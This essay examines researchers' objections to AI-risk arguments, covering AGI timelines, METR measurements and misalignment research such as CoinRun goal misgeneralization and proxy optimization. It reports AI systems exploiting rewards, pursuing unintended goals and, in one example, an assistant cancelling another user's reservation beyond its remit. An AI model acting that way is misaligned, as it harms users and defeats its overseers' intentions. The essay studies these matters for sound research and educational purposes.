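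Making these premises explicit can also show which disagreements depend on others. When the models compared Yampolskiy's argument with one by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, they found seven points of conflict. Four of them, including whether developers can build reliable guardrails, depended on whether superintelligence will arrive gradually. The models were apparently more reliable at detecting a conflict than at identifying the premises behind it. In comparisons about existential risk, the two extracting models both found the same conflict about 74% of the time but agreed exactly on the premises involved only about 60% of the time.

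To validate the method, two doctoral students extracted arguments from 30 randomly chosen summaries and then reviewed the models' output. In November 2025, at least one of them was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments. After the researchers revised the method, both students accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation in June 2026, and neither found anything invented. This is good evidence that the arguments match the summaries, but weaker evidence about what the guests assumed, because the second review used the same 30 summaries and nobody asked the guests whether they accepted the added premises. The models could also have counted a premise as implicit when the guest had stated it but the summary omitted it.

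The podcast guests include investors, economists and other public figures speaking to a general audience, so they are not a sample of machine-learning researchers. A safety researcher talking to a specialist may leave out different things, but the specialist can ask what the researcher meant, which nobody can do with a recording.

### One short pitch written out in full

Hobbhahn gives an example of a very short pitch. He asks people to think about how good GPT-3 is and how fast language models are improving, and then about where a similar system could be in ten years. What could go wrong, he asks, if people didn't understand this system or it became uncontrollable? He acknowledges that this is very simplified, but says it is usually enough for listeners to decide that someone should work on the problem. With that reaction as the conclusion, the complete argument might look like this:

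| Step | Type | How it appears in the pitch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. GPT-3 is already good at many language tasks. | Factual | Stated |
| 2. Language models are improving quickly. | Factual | Stated |
| 3. Whatever causes the improvement will keep working for ten years. | Causal | Added |
| 4. A similar system could be far more capable in ten years. | Forecast | Suggested by a question |
| 5. "More capable" includes abilities that could cause serious harm. | Definitional | Added |
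| 6. People will give the system enough access to use those abilities. | Forecast | Added |
| 7. People may still be unable to understand or control it. | Forecast | Introduced with "if" |
| 8. A capable system that people can't understand or control could cause serious harm. | Causal | Suggested by a question |
| 9. This harm is bad enough to deserve attention now. | Evaluative | Added |
| 10. Work that begins now could make it less likely. | Causal | Added |

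Other people could divide the steps differently, but each added premise gives a listener something specific to doubt. Someone who rejects step 5 may expect language models to become excellent writers and remain harmless. Someone who rejects step 10 may accept all the others and still think research should wait until we have a clearer idea of what the dangerous systems will look like.

The table also shows that a listener can accept the pitch without accepting premises 2 and 3 of the AI risk argument, because the system doesn't need goals of its own or a reason to resist shutdown. By contrast, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) begins with the claim that superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed and gives reasons that a listener can question, for example that goal-directed behavior is economically valuable. Hobbhahn's word "uncontrollable" could refer to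 a system that pursues its own goals or equally to one that fails unpredictably.

Listeners can agree with the pitch for a reason it didn't give. Most of the people Hobbhahn spoke to thought that intentional harm, such as government surveillance, was a much bigger problem than unintended effects. When he asks them what could go wrong, they may think of surveillance and agree that someone should work on it. Their agreement would give him no reason to look for the premises missing from his argument, as an objection might.

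### Telling a gap from a misunderstanding

Some objections arise because the listener has misunderstood the explainer. Hobbhahn met people who thought AI safety was about fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI. An explainer can check for this by asking the listener to restate the step they object to. If the restatement is wrong, the explainer can correct it and ask whether the objection still applies.

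When a listener objects to an argument, the explainer can suppose that the objection is right and see what would follow. If one of the stated premises would then be false, the two disagree about that premise. If the stated premises could all still be true but the conclusion would be much less likely, the argument has a gap. The explainer should then write down the claim that would close the gap and try to defend that claim.

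The Moore's law objection reveals a gap in Hobbhahn's pitch. If language models have improved quickly until now but then stop improving, steps 1 and 2 would be true and step 4 false. To rule this out, the pitch needs the unstated step 3, or something like it. By contrast, someone who says that GPT-3 produces only fluent nonsense is denying step 1, which Hobbhahn did state.

An argument can leave out details without having a gap. Heck (2026) argues in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that scientific explanations are always incomplete, because any effect depends on many causes and conditions. A listener can always ask for more detail. For example, the pitch doesn't specify which company will build the system, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that. To test whether an added premise is necessary, the explainer can remove it and check whether the conclusion is still as well supported.

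A listener may also reject the argument by a rule of thumb, without examining any of its steps. Krueger's 2019 post *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* collects eight such rules. By these rules, the concern is suspect because it comes from outsiders and from science fiction, and because people who predicted disaster from earlier technologies were usually wrong. The listener may also find the prediction too extreme, too far off, impossible to test and lacking a concrete account of how it would happen. Finally, a researcher whose own systems are "dumb as doorknobs" has no experience that would make it believable. Krueger thinks researchers may be right to use such rules, since nobody has time to study every alarming claim. Hobbhahn suspects that the few senior academics he spoke to were more dismissive partly because they had seen earlier waves of excitement about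 AI fade.

The explainer can recognize a rule of thumb by asking whether the listener would raise the same objection to any argument from the same source or with an equally extreme conclusion. A listener could say "It sounds like science fiction" about a sound argument as easily as a faulty one, so the objection doesn't identify which step is wrong. It may still be a reason to start with a low probability that the conclusion is true. If most past warnings of this kind were false, the next one probably is too, unless its supporters have unusually good evidence.

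Many objections start as rules of thumb and become more specific when the explainer asks which step they affect. A researcher who says that current systems are stupid may mean only that the idea feels absurd, or may have a technical reason to think that existing training methods cannot produce long-term planning. The technical reason is an objection to premise 1. A listener who says "nobody has explained how it would happen" can reveal a gap by pointing to an event in the explainer's story that has no stated cause.

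Krueger wrote the descriptions from the point of view of someone who has barely encountered the arguments, and thought that many of the reactions reflected misunderstandings. A commenter who worked on AGI safety complained that some of the entries were deliberate strawmen. Another commenter found two objections in "it's not empirically testable". The first was that people can only trust claims they have already tested, which would rule out most warnings about the future. The second was that researchers do better work when they get quick feedback, which they can't get for a problem that allows only one attempt. The second objection had kept this commenter away from AGI safety for years, and still seemed a major difficulty even after they decided the work was worthwhile. An explainer who grouped both objections under the same rule of thumb would miss a serious point about premise 4.

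In all these tests, the explainer decides what counts as a correct restatement and which premise is missing, and has an interest in calling an objection a misunderstanding. As a check, the explainer should write down the missing premise and ask the listener whether it is the claim they doubt. If the listener says no, the explainer has not yet understood the objection. If several listeners misunderstand the same step in the same way, the explanation is probably at fault, perhaps because it uses a word such as "safety" or "control" without defining it.

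## The first premise: generally capable AI will be built

Researchers who reject premise 1 do not all reject the same claim. Some may think that no machine could ever match a person, while others may expect machines to do so eventually, but not with neural networks and not for centuries. Gates's question allowed for both views. After describing the progress since 2012, Gates asked about a "CEO AI" or a "scientist AI", whether it came from scaling up existing methods or from a new approach: "do you think this will ever happen, and if so when?"

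### Whether and when

At some point in the conversation, 73 of the 97 interviewees said that generally capable AI would be built, and 30 said that it would not. Nine people are in both groups because they said "never" but also gave a date. Four of the nine put it more than 200 years away, three between 50 and 200 years, and two within 50. The analysts checked four of these transcripts and found that the date came later in the conversation, so some people probably moved away from "never" as they talked. Others may have said "more than 200 years" as a polite way of still saying "never".

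Of the people interviewed, 23 gave a date within 50 years, 29 gave a date 50 to 200 years away, 13 gave a later date, and 20 gave a very wide range. Some gave more than one of these answers. Premise 1 requires AGI within a time that matters. If that means about 50 years, close to Carlsmith's cutoff of 2070, only 23 of the 97 clearly accepted the whole premise. Another 16 gave a very wide range without naming a date that early. The larger figure of 73 counts people who thought that AGI would exist someday.

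Working on language models did not lead people to expect AGI soon. The interviews included about a dozen researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced GPT-3. None of them named a date within 50 years, except possibly some who gave a very wide range.

People who said "never" were also less likely to accept the arguments for premises 2 and 3. Those premises concern what AGI would be like if it existed, so doubts about its arrival shouldn't count against them. Some interviewees may have counted the same doubt twice.

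### Reasons for "never"

The most common reason for answering "never" was that current progress doesn't lead to AGI. In a talk on the interim results, Gates (2022) gave the typical answer as "I can't see it based on current progress". One of Field's respondents wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Only 27% of Field's respondents agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI. On the five-point scale, academics averaged 2.40, people in industry 2.29, and the handful of safety researchers 3.57.

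This objection is about today's methods, but Gates asked about AGI by any route. A skeptic who concludes "never" must also assume that no later method will work. An explainer who responds by listing what language models can do has not addressed that assumption.

Some interviewees raised objections that would apply to any method of building generally capable AI. They said that human biology or creativity is special, that intelligence needs a body, or that engineers must first understand the brain completely. Gates often replied that evolution produced human intelligence, and that human engineers are more efficient than evolution in many ways. The example of evolution shows that a process with no understanding of the brain can produce general intelligence. The reply is weaker against the view that biology is essential, because everything evolution has made is biological. It also doesn't establish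 when generally capable AI will be built.

Other interviewees expected people to see that AGI would be dangerous and stop before building it. Gates doubted that people are good at stopping something with so much money and power behind it. A skeptic who thinks AGI will never be built because people would find it too dangerous may well already accept much of the case for premises 2 to 5.

Many skeptics said that AGI would require a paradigm shift, meaning a new basic approach to replace deep learning. The Astral Codex Ten essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that this need not mean a long wait. It relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If t years have passed since the last breakthrough, one version of the rule gives the probability of another within s years as

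P = s / (t + s)

With t = 16 for deep learning, the probability reaches 25% after about five years, which matches the essay's figure. For an advance as important as the language model, the essay's figure is three years.

The same formula gives a 25% chance that the next breakthrough on the scale of deep learning will take more than 48 years. It therefore supports great uncertainty, which is a problem for anyone who is sure that AGI is far away or sure that it is near. The formula also ignores everything researchers know about the problem, and it estimates the date of a breakthrough, which AGI may follow only years later. Eight years passed between AlexNet and GPT-3. Still, a skeptic who says "it needs a new paradigm" has to explain why the new paradigm will be slow to arrive. One reader of the interview transcripts that Gates published commented that when a field gets stuck, progress normally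 comes from a side branch that doesn't share the main branch's problem. If so, the limits of the main branch are little help in predicting when the new paradigm will arrive.

### What counts as AGI

Gates's talk alone mentions several definitions of AGI, including two from earlier forecasts, one from a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers and the other from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions.

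| Who answered | What would have to exist | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gates's 97 interviewees, 2022 | AI with the cognitive abilities to replace all current human jobs | 73 expected it at some point |
| 352 researchers, 2016 | Unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Even odds by about 2061 |
| Metaculus forecasters, mid-2022 | AI that passes a Turing test, a language-reasoning test, a school mathematics exam and an Atari game | 2030 |
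| Field's respondents | AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists | 42% agreed that it is too far away to worry about |

The two dates differ by about 31 years, partly because the forecasts came from different people six years apart, but also because the definitions differ greatly. A system could pass all four Metaculus tests and still be unable to run a company. An explainer who quotes the early date and then describes an AI executive is applying the forecast to a more capable system than it covers, without saying so.

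One interviewee described Gates's question as "more of a sociological question than it is a technical question", because the problems and algorithms that people call AI have changed so much in 50 years. The explainer can avoid this difficulty by dropping the label and asking about a particular ability, such as running a company for a year without help.

### Extending a trend

Two of Field's respondents objected to predictions based on graphs. The one who brought up Moore's law argued that trends can't predict the future at all, because if they could, investors could get rich by following them. The other compared the text they had read to Ray Kurzweil's books, and accused Kurzweil of inferring human-level intelligence from a chip with as many transistors as the brain has neurons.

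Moore's law is a good test of the first objection. In 1971, the smallest features on Intel's first microprocessor were about 10 micrometers wide. If that width halves every four years, it reaches the spacing between silicon atoms after about 60 years and the Planck length, the absurd result the respondent had in mind, after about 400. The trend therefore had to end, but someone who used it in 1971 to predict the chips of 1981 would have done well. The objection is strong against forecasts that run far beyond the period of the data or past a known limit, but weak against shorter ones. The comparison with investing doesn't help the objection either, because traders who notice a trend in share prices act on it and so help to end it, whereas predicting a trend in transistor size doesn't have that effect.

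The nearest equivalent for AI comes from METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do on their own. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put this "time horizon" at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. Since 2019, the horizon had doubled about every 196 days. Extending GPT-4's figure at that rate gives only about 80 minutes for August 2025, so the prediction would have been too low, whereas the respondent feared it would be too high. This isn't a fair test, because METR calculated the rate from data that include the later models. A correction METR made in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20%, which is too little to close the gap.

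METR's tasks are now too short to show whether the trend continues. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Going from 16 hours to a month of full-time work would take about 22 months if the horizon doubles every 196 days, or about 10 months if it doubles every 89 days, the rate METR found for the years since 2024. Both forecasts cover a shorter period than the data behind them, so the Moore's law objection is weak here.

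The objection about Kurzweil is harder to answer, because a quantity may keep rising as predicted and still not measure intelligence. A chip could match the number of neurons in a brain without being intelligent, and a model could complete software tasks half the time without being able to do an executive's job.

### From test scores to general work

Anyone who argues from rising test scores that a "CEO AI" will be built assumes that success on tests carries over to work in general. *Ilya Sutskever Spills the Beans on AGI* (Wegner, 2026) quotes an exchange that casts doubt on this assumption. Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, was puzzled that models do so well on hard tests while their economic impact "seems to be dramatically behind".

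The gap could have two causes. Companies may be slow to reorganize around a new technology, in which case the models are already more useful than the economic figures suggest. Or developers may have trained the models on problems much like the tests, and left them weak at everything else. Sutskever's remark is consistent with both. A better test would be whether firms that have fully adopted the models can now hand over entire jobs to them, including the parts that nobody has written down as a task.

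METR's measure is closer to real work than an exam is, but it has some of the same problem. A system that fails half of its assignments needs someone to check all of them. Most jobs also involve goals that change, colleagues who disagree and results that take months to appear, so they are hard to turn into tasks with a clear score.

### Two ways of reasoning about future systems

Explainers and skeptics can disagree about the same evidence because they start from different approaches. Jacob Steinhardt tried to describe both in his 2022 series *More Is Different for AI*, which ranked first with Gates and Burns's raters. In the passages that Field quotes, he calls them "Engineering" and "Philosophy". Engineers learn from existing and past systems, and look for problems that are already serious or that are minor now but likely to get worse. People who take the Philosophy approach think about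 "the limit of very advanced systems". They are willing to use thought experiments that would be implausible for current systems, and to reason about a system without knowing many of its details.

The engineer assumes that future systems will resemble present ones closely enough for today's evidence to apply, while the philosopher assumes that the details will stop mattering once a system is capable enough. People who use either approach seldom state these assumptions.

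Steinhardt came mostly from the engineering side, but thought that machine-learning researchers undervalued the philosophical side. His title, "More Is Different for AI", comes from an essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that a large enough change in quantity can produce a new kind of behavior. A large amount of uranium packed together starts a chain reaction, for example, while a small amount does not. Machine learning has had several such surprises, so an engineer guided by its history should expect more and can't rely only on present systems. Steinhardt also argued that findings from existing systems often apply surprisingly far beyond them, which is a reason not to rely on thought experiments alone.

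One of Gates's published interviews shows the two approaches in conflict. The interviewee described GPT-3 as a mixture of many personalities, learned from many writers, and asked whether such a system could carry out a plan or whether some personalities would interfere with another's goal. Gates suggested training the model on a single person's writing. The interviewee replied that this would take a very large amount of text and asked whether Gates had any idea how much.

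Readers of the transcript then argued both sides. One agreed that Gates's suggestion would fail, because people write down only a fraction of what they know, but thought that a user's prompt can keep the model to one personality and that the interviewee had therefore exaggerated the difficulty. Another argued that developers will eventually remove incoherence, because they want capable systems and incoherence makes a system less capable. This reader compared the process to a flight that is turbulent at first but smooth higher up, where its path is easier to predict.

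The interviewee knew more about GPT-3 than Gates did, and was right about the data. The exchange also showed that Gates's story of the AI executive depended on the unstated premise that ordinary capability work would make systems coherent enough to follow a long plan. METR's results now support that premise fairly well, since a model that kept switching personalities could hardly finish tasks that take a skilled person hours.

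### Capability without autonomy

Another of Field's respondents wrote that "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal", meaning that a system can have a lot of one without the other. The respondent added that current language models have no motivations or objectives. Gates's examples don't separate the two. A CEO has to make decisions and act on them, but a "scientist AI" could be a system that only answers questions. Field's definition of AGI also covers both kinds of system, because it concerns only skill at research. A skeptic could therefore accept premise 1 on Field's definition and still expect AGI to remain a tool.

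The respondent is right that capability doesn't logically imply autonomy, so the explainer must argue separately that developers will choose to build systems that act on their own. Carlsmith's second premise, about incentives, supports this. METR's measurements show that developers have already started building such systems, because its tasks require a model to take many steps without help. The measurements don't show that the models have motivations, but the later premises require only a system that competently pursues the goals it is given, as an executive with no "intrinsic" motivation could pursue the profit the company's owner asks for.

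### If AGI is far away

Forty-two percent of Field's respondents agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. This statement combines a forecast with a judgment about what to do. Someone could expect AGI in 80 years and reject the statement, or expect it in 20 and accept it. At least 19% must have agreed with both this statement and the one that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Some of them may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI.

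If AGI is far away, it can make sense to wait before working on safety. Several interviewees told Gates that they couldn't design safety measures without knowing what type of AGI they were for. In the talk, Gates sympathized with a similar argument that the failures of future systems are hard to predict until those systems are closer. Someone worrying about alignment in the 1950s could have made little progress without knowing about deep learning. Gates said that people should probably wait if AGI is 300 years and several paradigms away. Gates rejects waiting because AGI might come in 10 to 40 years, so this disagreement does depend on the forecast.

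However, the relevant part of the forecast is the probability that AGI arrives before useful safety research can be completed, not the median date. If that research takes 15 years, a researcher whose median is 50 years away might still put a 10% probability on AGI arriving within that time. An explainer who asks only when AGI will arrive will learn the median but not this probability.

### Where the disagreement stands in 2026

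Some of the objections from 2022 are weaker now. Interviewees who thought the field wasn't progressing fast enough spoke before GPT-4's release, and the time horizon that METR measures grew about sixtyfold in the two and a half years after it. GPT-3's incoherence is no longer a good reason to doubt that a model can carry out a plan lasting hours. This progress doesn't show that AGI will follow, but a skeptic now needs a different reason to doubt it.

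Experts still forecast AGI later than many people who explain AI risk do. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) set a demanding standard for AGI: it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. In April and May, the institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming the panel does agree, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) by 2050. The institute also says, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. This is a reason to move the dates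 earlier, but only to the extent that benchmark results are a guide to performance in whole occupations.

Many researchers still object that current methods can't lead to AGI, and the objection is unresolved. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* describes a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which a panel of hundreds of researchers was skeptical of current approaches. *Insights from the Frontier* (Kinas, 2026) compares January 2026 interviews with Yann LeCun and the heads of several AI companies, among others. According to its summary, the abilities today's systems lack include learning continually after training, planning over long periods and modeling how the world works. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, 2026) quotes LeCun as saying in September that large language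 models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

LeCun's objection is about the route to AGI, so he could be right about language models and premise 1 could still be true. If he is right, AGI will probably come later, and research on today's models may not apply to it. Success on longer METR tasks can't settle the matter alone, because a model might complete them and still fail at work that requires it to keep learning for months. A model that took over a whole job, and learned the unfamiliar parts as a new employee does, would be much stronger evidence against him.

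## The second premise: AI will pursue goals its designers did not intend

LeCun also disagrees with the second premise. According to Todd's *Why AI won't do what we want by default*, LeCun thinks getting AI to follow instructions and respect human values is an engineering problem like any other, and that engineers will eventually solve it. Several of Gates's interviewees said much the same, and others doubted the premise for quite different reasons.

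### One question, two claims

Gates asked about the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize "exactly what their designers intended", "and this is dangerous". The first claim is hard to deny, since hardly any product does exactly what its designers intended. The claim that this is dangerous is much stronger. A researcher could therefore call the argument valid while thinking about the first claim, and invalid a few minutes later while thinking about the second.

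This may be one reason why at least 18 people were counted both among the 55 who called the argument valid and among the 58 who called it invalid. On premise 1, where Gates asked only whether and when AGI would arrive, nine people gave both answers. The counts can't rule out that people instead changed their minds as Gates argued with them. Asking separately about the intentions and the danger would have helped to settle which explanation is right.

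The imaginary executive has a similar weakness, because the example doesn't explain why a badly specified goal would lead to a disaster instead of poor results for the company. It does make the technical difficulty easy to see, since an accountant can measure the profit that the company's owner asks for, but nobody has a formula for exploitation. A reader of *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* suggested using the example more widely with people who know AI.

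In the talk, Gates uses premise 3 to explain why a mismatch between the system's goals and people's could be dangerous. People who use resources the system needs, or who try to modify it, would become obstacles. But premise 3 came later in the interviews, so interviewees had to judge whether a mismatch was dangerous before they had heard the main reason for thinking it was.

About 30% of researchers in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by acting for reward, never accepted the argument, compared with roughly 60% in computer vision and in natural language processing. Unlike the figures for deep learning, these were similar however the taggers labeled people's fields. Reinforcement-learning researchers may have been more receptive because they write reward functions and have watched systems exploit them. But each group had only about 11 to 21 people, and the analysts compared a dozen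 fields, so some gaps of this size could easily be due to chance.

### "Ordinary progress will solve it"

Gates found this objection confusing, and replied that companies may not have the right incentives to align their systems with human values. A skeptic can reasonably answer that customers don't want a system that ignores them, so companies do have a reason to make AI follow instructions. In March 2022, as the interviews were ending, Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues at OpenAI published *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, in which they trained models using people's comparisons of different answers. Raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, so this alignment research also made a better product.

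A stronger reply is that this method depends on people being able to judge the answers. When they can, they can correct any faults they find and check again. For this reason, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* accepts that overseeing systems less intelligent than humans should not be very hard. But the work of a system more intelligent than humans may be too complex for people to follow, and its faults too subtle for them to catch. Training would then reward answers that look right to people, even when they are wrong. The skeptic needs a reason to expect that people will still be able to judge the answers, perhaps with help from other AI systems.

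"Ordinary progress" can also mean that researchers will recognize the problem, work on it and succeed. Someone who means this already accepts that alignment is a real problem, so arguing that the problem exists does not answer their objection.

### "People are misaligned too"

Some interviewees reasoned that civilization has survived even though people lie, cheat and disagree about values, so misaligned AI would be no worse. Gates argued that it might be worse, because a very general AI system might have far more power than most people. People also share a biology and much of their culture, so their values probably differ less from each other than an AI system's might differ from theirs. Gates added that developers have a chance to align AI systems because they build them.

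The last reason is a good case for working on alignment, but it doesn't show that misaligned AI would be worse than misaligned people. The argument from similarity is weaker for language models, which learn from a huge amount of human writing and may pick up human values along with knowledge. The argument from power is the most important because it challenges the assumption that past harm sets an upper limit on future harm.

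In *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022), Duvenaud, a sympathetic machine-learning researcher, says he thinks oppressive governments are already dangerous enough to ruin civilization permanently, and that their incompetence has saved people so far. If he is right, humanity's survival is little evidence of what would happen if a misaligned government or AI system were highly competent.

Duvenaud also compares humans to something that other primates built, "very slightly smarter than them, and very slightly unaligned", after which nothing the monkeys did mattered. The comparison makes the difference in power vivid, but it is poor evidence that slight misalignment is enough to cause that outcome. Nobody trained humans to serve monkeys, and human goals are not close to what monkeys would have wanted.

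### "Perfect alignment is not needed"

This objection identifies a gap in Gates's question. Getting from "not exactly what the designers intended" to "dangerous" requires the further premise that the harm from a small mismatch grows as the system gains capability or authority.

CSIRO's *AI Alignment* describes a personal AI assistant that a user asked to book gym classes. The gym's software did not enforce the booking limits it displayed, so the assistant booked further ahead than the gym allowed. When the user asked to be moved up a waitlist, the assistant canceled another person's reservation. The result was a nuisance, but a system that did the same with authority over a hospital's operating rooms could kill someone.

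There is also a mathematical argument that greater capability makes errors worse. Its best-known version is *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. It models a situation, which Imbue's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT* (2021) calls common, in which users can express their true goals to an AI system only through a proxy. The things people value compete for limited resources, and the proxy covers only some of those things.

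For a simple example, suppose that a company has 10 units of money to divide between growth, g, and safety, s. The owner values the result at

V = ln g + ln s

where ln is the natural logarithm, but the AI executive's objective includes only growth. It starts with one unit on growth and keeps moving money from safety.

| Growth | Safety | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
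| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

At first, optimizing the incomplete objective makes the owner better off. A weak system that got only as far as the second row would look like a success. A more capable system goes further, and the owner's losses grow without limit as spending on safety approaches zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which the same thing happens with any incomplete proxy, if a system optimizes it for long enough.

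But the result depends on the formula. If the owner values the outcome at √g + √s, the best possible value is 4.47, and putting everything into growth still gives 3.16, a loss of 29%, which is bad but survivable. A skeptic who says that perfect alignment isn't needed may be assuming that most omissions are like this one. The explainer has to argue that at least one omission will involve something people can't live without.

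Training may make all of a system's values slightly wrong without leaving any out. A person describing a human face in words might forget the nostrils, but machine-learning systems trained on photographs produce very convincing faces, and systems may learn values in the same way. This possibility is a strong reply to the example of the forgotten safety budget. It is less reassuring if a powerful system searches for extreme outcomes, because these may be very unlike its training data, and a small error there could have large effects.

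*Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that alignment is not all-or-nothing, but that partial alignment is still likely to be catastrophic whether AI progress is fast or slow. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell are more optimistic about gradual correction. In their model, people can do better by updating the proxy along the way. The owner in the example would get the best possible result by changing the objective at the second row. Whether a small error leads to disaster therefore depends partly on whether people can still correct the system, which premises 3 and 4 address.

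### "Nobody will write such an objective"

Other interviewees thought that future engineers would not write a reward function that caused these problems. The boat race is a partial answer, since its designers did not mean to reward circling. But in Gates's story, the AI executive maximizes whatever its owner tells it to, which assumes that the training objective becomes the system's goal. A listener who accepts that assumption will naturally think the solution is to write a better objective.

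Training doesn't install a goal in this way. In one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning, the system takes an action a, receives a reward R, and the computer updates the parameters:

θ ← θ + ηR∇log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability that the system assigned to the action it took. A positive reward makes that action more likely in similar situations, and a negative one makes it less likely. The reward only sets the size and direction of the change. The system may never observe the reward, and it can keep acting after training ends, when there is no reward.

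In *Reward is not the optimization target*, a July 2022 post addressed to other safety researchers, Alex Turner argued that systems trained by reinforcement learning will probably not value reward itself above everything else. Turner imagines a person who presses a reward button whenever a system puts trash in a trash can. As it puts the trash away, the system is probably processing information about the trash and the can, so training strengthens whatever led it to do that. It doesn't follow that the system will come to care about the button.

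Some skeptics may have objected to the assumption that Turner criticized before he did. In the talk, Gates lists "reward functions don't work this way" among the interviewees' objections to premise 3, and the interviews took place several months before Turner's post. The short summary doesn't show what those researchers meant, however.

Without the assumption that a system's goal will match its reward, the explainer can no longer infer that a system rewarded for profit will want profit above all else, nor can the skeptic infer that a well-chosen reward will produce a good goal.

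In Nautilus' *Scary AI Is More "Fantasia" Than "Terminator"*, an interviewee expects rewarding good behavior and punishing bad behavior to fail, and compares this training to natural selection. The comparison is usually that evolution favored people who left more descendants, yet people use contraception. Evolution produced desires, including one for sex, that led to descendants in the environment where they evolved. A skeptic can reply that nobody checked evolution's results and corrected them, while developers do this with their models every day. The comparison shows that selection for one outcome can produce a desire for another, but not how often this happens when someone supervises the process.

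### When the reward is right and the goal is wrong

Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues tested this directly in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained a system on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the system for getting the coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the system still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

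The reward was correct throughout. During training, "get the coin" and "go to the right" led to the same behavior, so both earned the same reward. The researchers use "goal misgeneralization" for cases like this, where a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something its designers didn't intend.

A machine-learning researcher may recognize this as an ordinary failure under distribution shift, in which a system meets situations unlike those in its training data. The usual remedy is to add more varied data, and it works here. When the researchers placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, the system missed it much less often. But this remedy helps only if the developers think of the right thing to vary. Goal misgeneralization also differs from other failures under distribution shift because the system remains competent. An image classifier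 that fails on unfamiliar photographs gives wrong answers, while the CoinRun system ran skillfully to the wrong place.

Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann brought these ideas together in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, which they wrote for machine-learning researchers. According to 80,000 Hours, the first version dates from August 2022 and a revision from that December. A later version appeared in 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper defines AGI as a system that applies general cognitive skills, such as planning and memory, at or above human level across a wide range of real-world tasks.

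"The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" defines a network as having an internally represented goal if it represents features of the world and uses them to predict and choose among outcomes. The paper describes three ways such a goal could differ from the intended one. The reward may contain a consistent error, as when human raters prefer confident answers to accurate ones. The network may learn to pursue some part of the feedback process itself, such as the number a test displays. Or it may learn to pursue something that merely accompanied success during training, such as reaching the right-hand end of a CoinRun level.

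This version does not assume that the reward becomes the goal or that anyone writes a foolish objective. It is also weaker than the claim Gates read out, that highly intelligent systems "will fail" to do exactly what was intended. Ngo and his coauthors argue that AGI could learn misaligned goals if developers don't make a substantial effort to prevent it, so a skeptic who expects developers to make that effort can agree with them.

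Someone can still reject this version of the premise by doubting that networks form such goals at all. A network could instead learn many habits, each of which works in some situations, without comparing outcomes. The CoinRun result fits both possibilities, since a habit of running to the right would produce the same behavior as a goal of reaching the right-hand end.

### Russell's version in three surveys

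Field's nine statements did not cover premise 2, but AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped to found, has asked published machine-learning researchers about it three times. Respondents read a summary by Stuart Russell, who argues that a system's objective may not match human values, which are hard to define, and that a capable system will try to preserve itself and gain resources to succeed at its task. He also includes the step missing from Gates's question, which is that if an objective depends on only some of the variables, a system that optimizes it will often push the others to extreme values, and one of those may be something people care about.

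The survey asked whether this argument "points at an important problem". In 2016, 39% of respondents called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, compared with 58% in 2022 and 54% in 2023. The 2022 survey went to authors from the same two conferences, in the same year, as most of Gates's interviewees. ChatGPT was released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and produced no obvious increase, though the comparison is imprecise because the 2023 survey covered more conferences and journals.

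These figures are not directly comparable with Gates's. A researcher can think a problem is important without expecting it to cause a disaster, and Russell's summary combines premises 2 and 3. The summary also treats the objective as something people assign to the system, which is the assumption Turner criticized. In 2023, 57% thought the problem was harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on now. Someone who accepts the argument but expects AGI to be far away could reasonably hold both views.

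### Unintended behavior in current models

Some interviewees who didn't want to work on alignment told Gates that they would need to see examples in current systems. Language models have made such examples easier to provide. But a modern model can also explain what "avoid side effects" means, so a skeptic could reasonably conclude that the problem of conveying human intentions to machines is largely solved.

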